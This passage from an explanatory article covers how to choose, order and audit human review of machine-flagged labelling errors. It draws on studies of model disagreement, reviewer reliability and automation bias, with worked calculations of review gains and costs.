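SpeciesNet would be the easiest to test, because its output file contains the scores of both models. Anyone with correctly labelled images could reapply the rules without the detector and count how many animal images would be labelled "blank". The verified images in Wildlife Insights are an obvious choice, but SpeciesNet may have been trained on some of them, and reviewers who could see its predictions may have accepted some of its mistakes.

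## How people review flagged cases

Animal Detect and Amazon did not compare disagreement with low confidence as ways to choose cases for review, but Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) did so for aviation safety reports in *The record is part of the task*. When the same number of cases was chosen each way, reviewing those chosen by disagreement found more errors.

### Two records of the same case

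For each incident, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System keeps the reporter's account, typically about 178 words long, and a synopsis of about 19 words that a NASA analyst writes later. Ihshaish and colleagues trained one model on the accounts and another on the synopses. Each model predicted whether the analyst had classed the main problem as the aircraft or as something else.

The two models disagreed on 11.3% of the 17,838 reports held out of training. The table shows how many of the synopsis model's errors a reviewer would find by starting with the disagreements or with that model's least confident predictions. The figures are averages over three training runs.

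| Share of reports reviewed | Errors found, disagreements first | Errors found, least confident first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 42% | 36% |
| 11% | 44% | 38% |
| 20% | 65% | 59% |
| 30% | 78% | 74% |

Disagreement did better at every budget from 1% to 30%. At 11%, it found about 110 more errors in roughly 1,960 reviewed reports.

The order in which reviewers check the disagreements also matters. A reviewer who had time for only 5% of the reports and chose disagreements at random would have found about 20% of the errors, no more than by choosing low-confidence reports.

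Many errors produced no disagreement between the models. When the models agreed, they were right 93.1% of the time, so both were wrong on about 6% of all reports. These shared errors made up more than half of the synopsis model's errors. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the share would have been only about one in eight.

Ihshaish and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. It compares records rather than levels of a label hierarchy. A check between fine and coarse labels would probably find a smaller share of the errors, because it misses most errors within a group, whereas both models in the study chose between the same two labels. The test set also contained equal numbers of the two labels, unlike real reports, so the 11.3% figure can't be used to estimate a team's workload. The same analyst writes the synopsis and assigns the label, so the comparison is possible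 only after the analyst has finished.

The study's main finding is that the choice of record can matter more than the choice of model. The task, at GE Aerospace, was to predict which assemblies a workshop had replaced in a cockpit display. The F1, averaged over four possible answers, was 0.33 using the customer's complaint, 0.78 using the technician's report and 0.91 using the description of the repair. Changing the model changed F1 by at most 0.09. Reviewers can often read a record written after the classifier ran, so a review tool should display it.

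### When the reference label is in doubt

GE's maintenance engineers and an academic also examined 168 apparent errors by a model that used the technician's reports. The reference label came from the company's record of the parts it had issued.

| Finding | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report and parts record conflict | 126 | 75% |
| Model error | 35 | 21% |
| Fault outside the four labels | 7 | 4% |

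In one conflict, the technician described a faulty processor card and a damaged key panel. The model predicted that the workshop had replaced both, but the parts record listed only the key panel. In 61 of the conflicts, the report described a faulty part but the company had issued no matching part. Some faults, such as a broken power-supply card, had no corresponding label, so the model could not classify them correctly.

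If the audit is right, someone needs to check the parts records for most of these "errors", and retraining the model wouldn't help. But the engineers saw the report, the label and the model's prediction together, which may have biased them towards the model's answer. They didn't measure how often they agreed with one another. They also didn't audit any predictions that matched the parts record, so the 75% doesn't show how common such conflicts are overall.

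### How reliable reviewers are

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured agreement between reviewers in a study of ImageNet, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning to flag 5,440 of 50,000 labels. Experts reviewed 934 flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones. They found label errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones, so a flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to have a label error. These errors include images where the label is right but a second label also fits. Without those images, the rates are 28% and 7%, and the ratio is about four.

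The experts looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, but still agreed on only 77% of the images. They settled the rest together.

Five crowd workers voted on each image, spending 5 seconds each. They judged 42% of the same flagged labels to be wrong, almost the same share as the experts did. But they accepted the model's suggested replacement for 25% of the images, compared with 18% for the experts, who more often decided that neither label fitted. Quick reviewers may be good enough to spot a wrong label, but choosing the right one takes more knowledge.

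In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023), seven reviewers checked 90,000 handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census that a model had read with low confidence or as invalid codes. They corrected 62.8% of them. Two people separately checked each of 9,000 images. They disagreed on 8.9%, and at least one of them expressed uncertainty about another 4.7%.

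Pedersen and colleagues conclude that one reviewer per image is enough. When two reviewers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the average reviewer was wrong on at least 4.5% of these images, which may be acceptable for difficult handwriting. The true rate could be higher, because two reviewers can agree on a wrong code. All the reviewers saw the model's code and could accept it by doing nothing, and one worried that it influenced her.

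Reviewers also find some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions. By analogy, an ordinary reviewer will probably notice a beagle labelled "pickup" but may miss a warbler labelled as the wrong species.

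A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. When participants had to type in the correct value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared after Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. An operator could still let reviewers report an error with one click and have somebody else supply the right label.

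### Whether to show the predictions

Seeing a wrong prediction can make even experienced reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

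The effect is also strong when there is no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to tag quotations from community conversations by theme. Without suggestions, majority votes matched 40% of GPT-4's tags. When people saw the tags first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not they knew the tags came from an AI. The suggestions didn't save time.

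Experts doing familiar work seem to be less affected. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. After seeing it, they changed from wrong to right in 29 of 560 assessments and from right to wrong in 38, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers of court cases had only a slight tendency to accept wrong recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found such a bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work.

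In most of these settings the AI is usually right, so its suggestions can help as well as harm, but flagged labels are unusually likely to be wrong. In the worked example, 68.5% of the flagged fine labels are wrong, so showing them would mislead reviewers more often than it helped. It is safer to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the predictions. This slows review somewhat if reviewers would otherwise scan many similar images at once, as Pedersen and colleagues' tool let them do with up to 60 images.

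Hiding only the uncertain predictions is a weaker remedy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases where the AI was wrong. They were right 62% of the time on their own, 50% with the AI's predictions, and 55% when the AI withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding predictions also increased false negatives, which can mean missing a disease.

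An earlier label can also sway a language model used as the reviewer. Duricic and Lacic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that including an earlier wrong label in the prompt blocked 48% of the corrections that models would otherwise have made, and changed 10.18% of their correct judgements to that wrong label. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor warning them to ignore the earlier label reduced the total effect. The simplest precaution is to leave the label out of the prompt.

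### What a review achieves

In the worked example, 80% of the 10,000 fine labels are right, and the 508 flags fall on 348 wrong labels and 160 right ones. Suppose that reviewers fix 90% of the wrong labels and spoil 2% of the right ones. Then:

fixed = 0.90 × 348 ≈ 313

spoiled = 0.02 × 160 ≈ 3

net gain = 313 − 3 = 310

Reviewing the 508 flagged inputs raises accuracy from 80% to 83.1%. If the same people had reviewed 508 inputs picked at random, accuracy would have risen only to 80.8%. At the ImageNet experts' pace of 67 seconds per image, one person would need about nine and a half hours to review the flagged inputs and 186 hours to review all 10,000.

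Even reviewers who made no mistakes would raise accuracy only slightly further, to 83.5%. The difference would be larger if reviewers fixed only 31% of the wrong labels, the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants caught conceptual errors, because accuracy would then reach only about 81%.

An operator can measure how often reviewers fix wrong labels and how often they spoil correct ones by adding cases with known answers to the queue, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly. The known cases should be as difficult as the real ones, because reviewers who catch every pickup truck labelled "beagle" may still miss one warbler species labelled as another.

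After the review, 1,690 labels are still wrong, and 1,652 of them were never flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments, shows the same limit. When reviewers checked only the cases flagged by the AI and fixed 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target. Perfect reviewers raised this to 21, but keeping the less accurate reviewers and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised it to 24. These simulated results suggest that an organisation should not spend its whole budget on reviewing flagged cases.

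### Ordering the queue

The cases most likely to be wrong are not always the ones to review first. A better order also takes into account how much harm an error would do and how long the review takes:

priority = (chance the label is wrong × chance the reviewer fixes it × cost of the error) / review time

Suppose a shop has flagged a shirt and a battery pack. Each takes a minute to check, and reviewers fix 90% of errors. The shirt's label has a 70% chance of being wrong, and a mistake costs $2. The battery's "safe to fly" label has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but a mistake costs $500. Reviewing the battery saves an expected $45, compared with $1.26 for the shirt.

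The same reasoning shows whether to review a case at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where checking a whole document takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. When the researchers gave an AI reviewer these figures, it checked nothing in some documents and everything in others, and switched near the 4.5% threshold.

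In the worked example, gaining one correct label takes about 1.6 reviews (508/310) among the flagged inputs and about 7 among the unflagged ones. If every wrong label does equal harm, reviewing nothing is best when that harm is less than the burden of 1.6 reviews, and reviewing everything is best when it is more than the burden of 7. The flags are useful when the harm is between these values, or when the budget is too small to review every input worth reviewing.

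Reviewers should answer the group question before the fine one. Someone who can tell a dog from a truck, but not a beagle from a harrier, can already sort the 508 flags into two piles:

| Answer to the group question | Flags | Wrong fine labels | Net gain from a specialist's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine label is in the wrong group | 300 | 300 | 270 |
| Fine label is in the right group | 208 | 48 | 40 |

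The first pile should go to a specialist, because every fine label in it is wrong. In the second pile, the group classifier was wrong and 77% of the fine labels are right, slightly less than the 80% for all inputs, so the specialist can leave these cases until later without losing much. The experiments on reviewers didn't test this order. Its benefit depends on people answering the group question correctly, which they may not do for a blurred photograph.

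Reviewers also need an easy way to pass on cases they can't decide. Pedersen and colleagues asked their reviewers to mark doubtful readings with symbols such as "??", which is better than a guess that looks like a firm answer. The professional transcribers discussed hard images with colleagues, but some of the less experienced reviewers thought this was against the rules. The professionals also missed being able to see the whole census page, since the tool showed only a small and sometimes badly cropped piece of it. With clear instructions and access to the original page, reviewers could probably resolve some cases before they reached a specialist.

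### Checking cases without a flag

Reviewing only flagged cases, like Amazon's 95% rule, can't measure recall. For that, someone must also review a random sample of unflagged cases.

In the worked example, 17.4% of the 9,492 unflagged labels are wrong. With a random sample of 400, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.174 × 0.826 / 400) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. A typical 95% range would run from about 13.7% to 21.1%, which corresponds to between 1,300 and 2,000 wrong labels without a flag. Since the flags contain 348 wrong labels, the recall of the check would be between 15% and 21%. This is precise enough to show that the check misses most errors.

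About 70 labels in the sample would be wrong, about 65 of them in the right group and only about four in the wrong one. A better group classifier could therefore catch very few of the missed errors, so the operator would do better to spend money on the fine classifier or on a second model that also chooses among specific labels.

Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 6% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, counting only flagged images. After experts found errors in 16% of a sample of unflagged images, the estimate rose to nearly 20%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest checking high-confidence codes but didn't check any themselves, so their study can't show how many errors remain in the rest of the census.

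Reviewers shouldn't see the predictions for this sample. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions, its average F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.47 against tags from people who hadn't. An operator who let reviewers see the predictions could conclude that few errors were left to find.

Even without this bias, reviewers miss some errors and report others that don't exist. If they catch a share r of the wrong labels and reject a share q of the right ones, the true error rate can be estimated as

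(share of labels rejected − q) / (r − q).

With r = 0.90 and q = 0.02, reviewers would reject 17.3% of the unflagged labels, close to the true 17.4%, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. With r = 0.31 and the same q, they would reject only 7%. The correction would recover the true rate only if the operator knew r and q, which is another reason to insert known cases.

### Using the corrections

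A correction can improve the system as well as a single label, provided the operator finds out what caused the error. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a procedure for language models that label texts according to a written codebook. A reviewer looks at five to ten examples of each common error and decides which of four causes applies. The remedies below adapt their scheme to fine and coarse classifiers:

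| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The model broke a clear rule | Improve or retrain the model |
| The rule is unclear or contradicts another | Rewrite the rule or correct the label hierarchy |
| The reference label is wrong or inconsistent | Correct the reference labels |
| The rules don't settle the question | Ask experts to decide what the label should mean |

Joy's request about an electricity bill belongs in the second row, and most of GE's conflicts seem to belong in the third. Retraining a model on those parts records without checking them could teach it to ignore what the technician wrote.

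Tai and Li rewrite a rule only if the same problem appears in most examples, and then test the new wording on texts they didn't use to find the problem. In a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, the rule for "assassination" could cover any body found with bullet wounds, even with no evidence that the killer had chosen that victim. After they clarified this rule and the one for "other", F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on new texts.

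A revision that helps one model can harm another. In a second codebook, new wording based on the errors of Google's Gemma raised Gemma's F1 on the target label by 0.044 but lowered the average F1 of Meta's Llama by 0.035. If the group and fine classifiers use the same written definitions, an operator who rewrites a category to help the group classifier should test the fine classifier too.

Retraining on corrected flagged cases carries a risk because these cases are not typical of all inputs. They include few within-group errors, the kind the check misses most often, so retraining does little to help the fine classifier avoid them. If both classifiers learn from the same corrections, they may also share more of their remaining mistakes. The number of flags would then fall even if the number of wrong labels didn't, so the operator should draw a new random sample of unflagged cases after each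 retraining.
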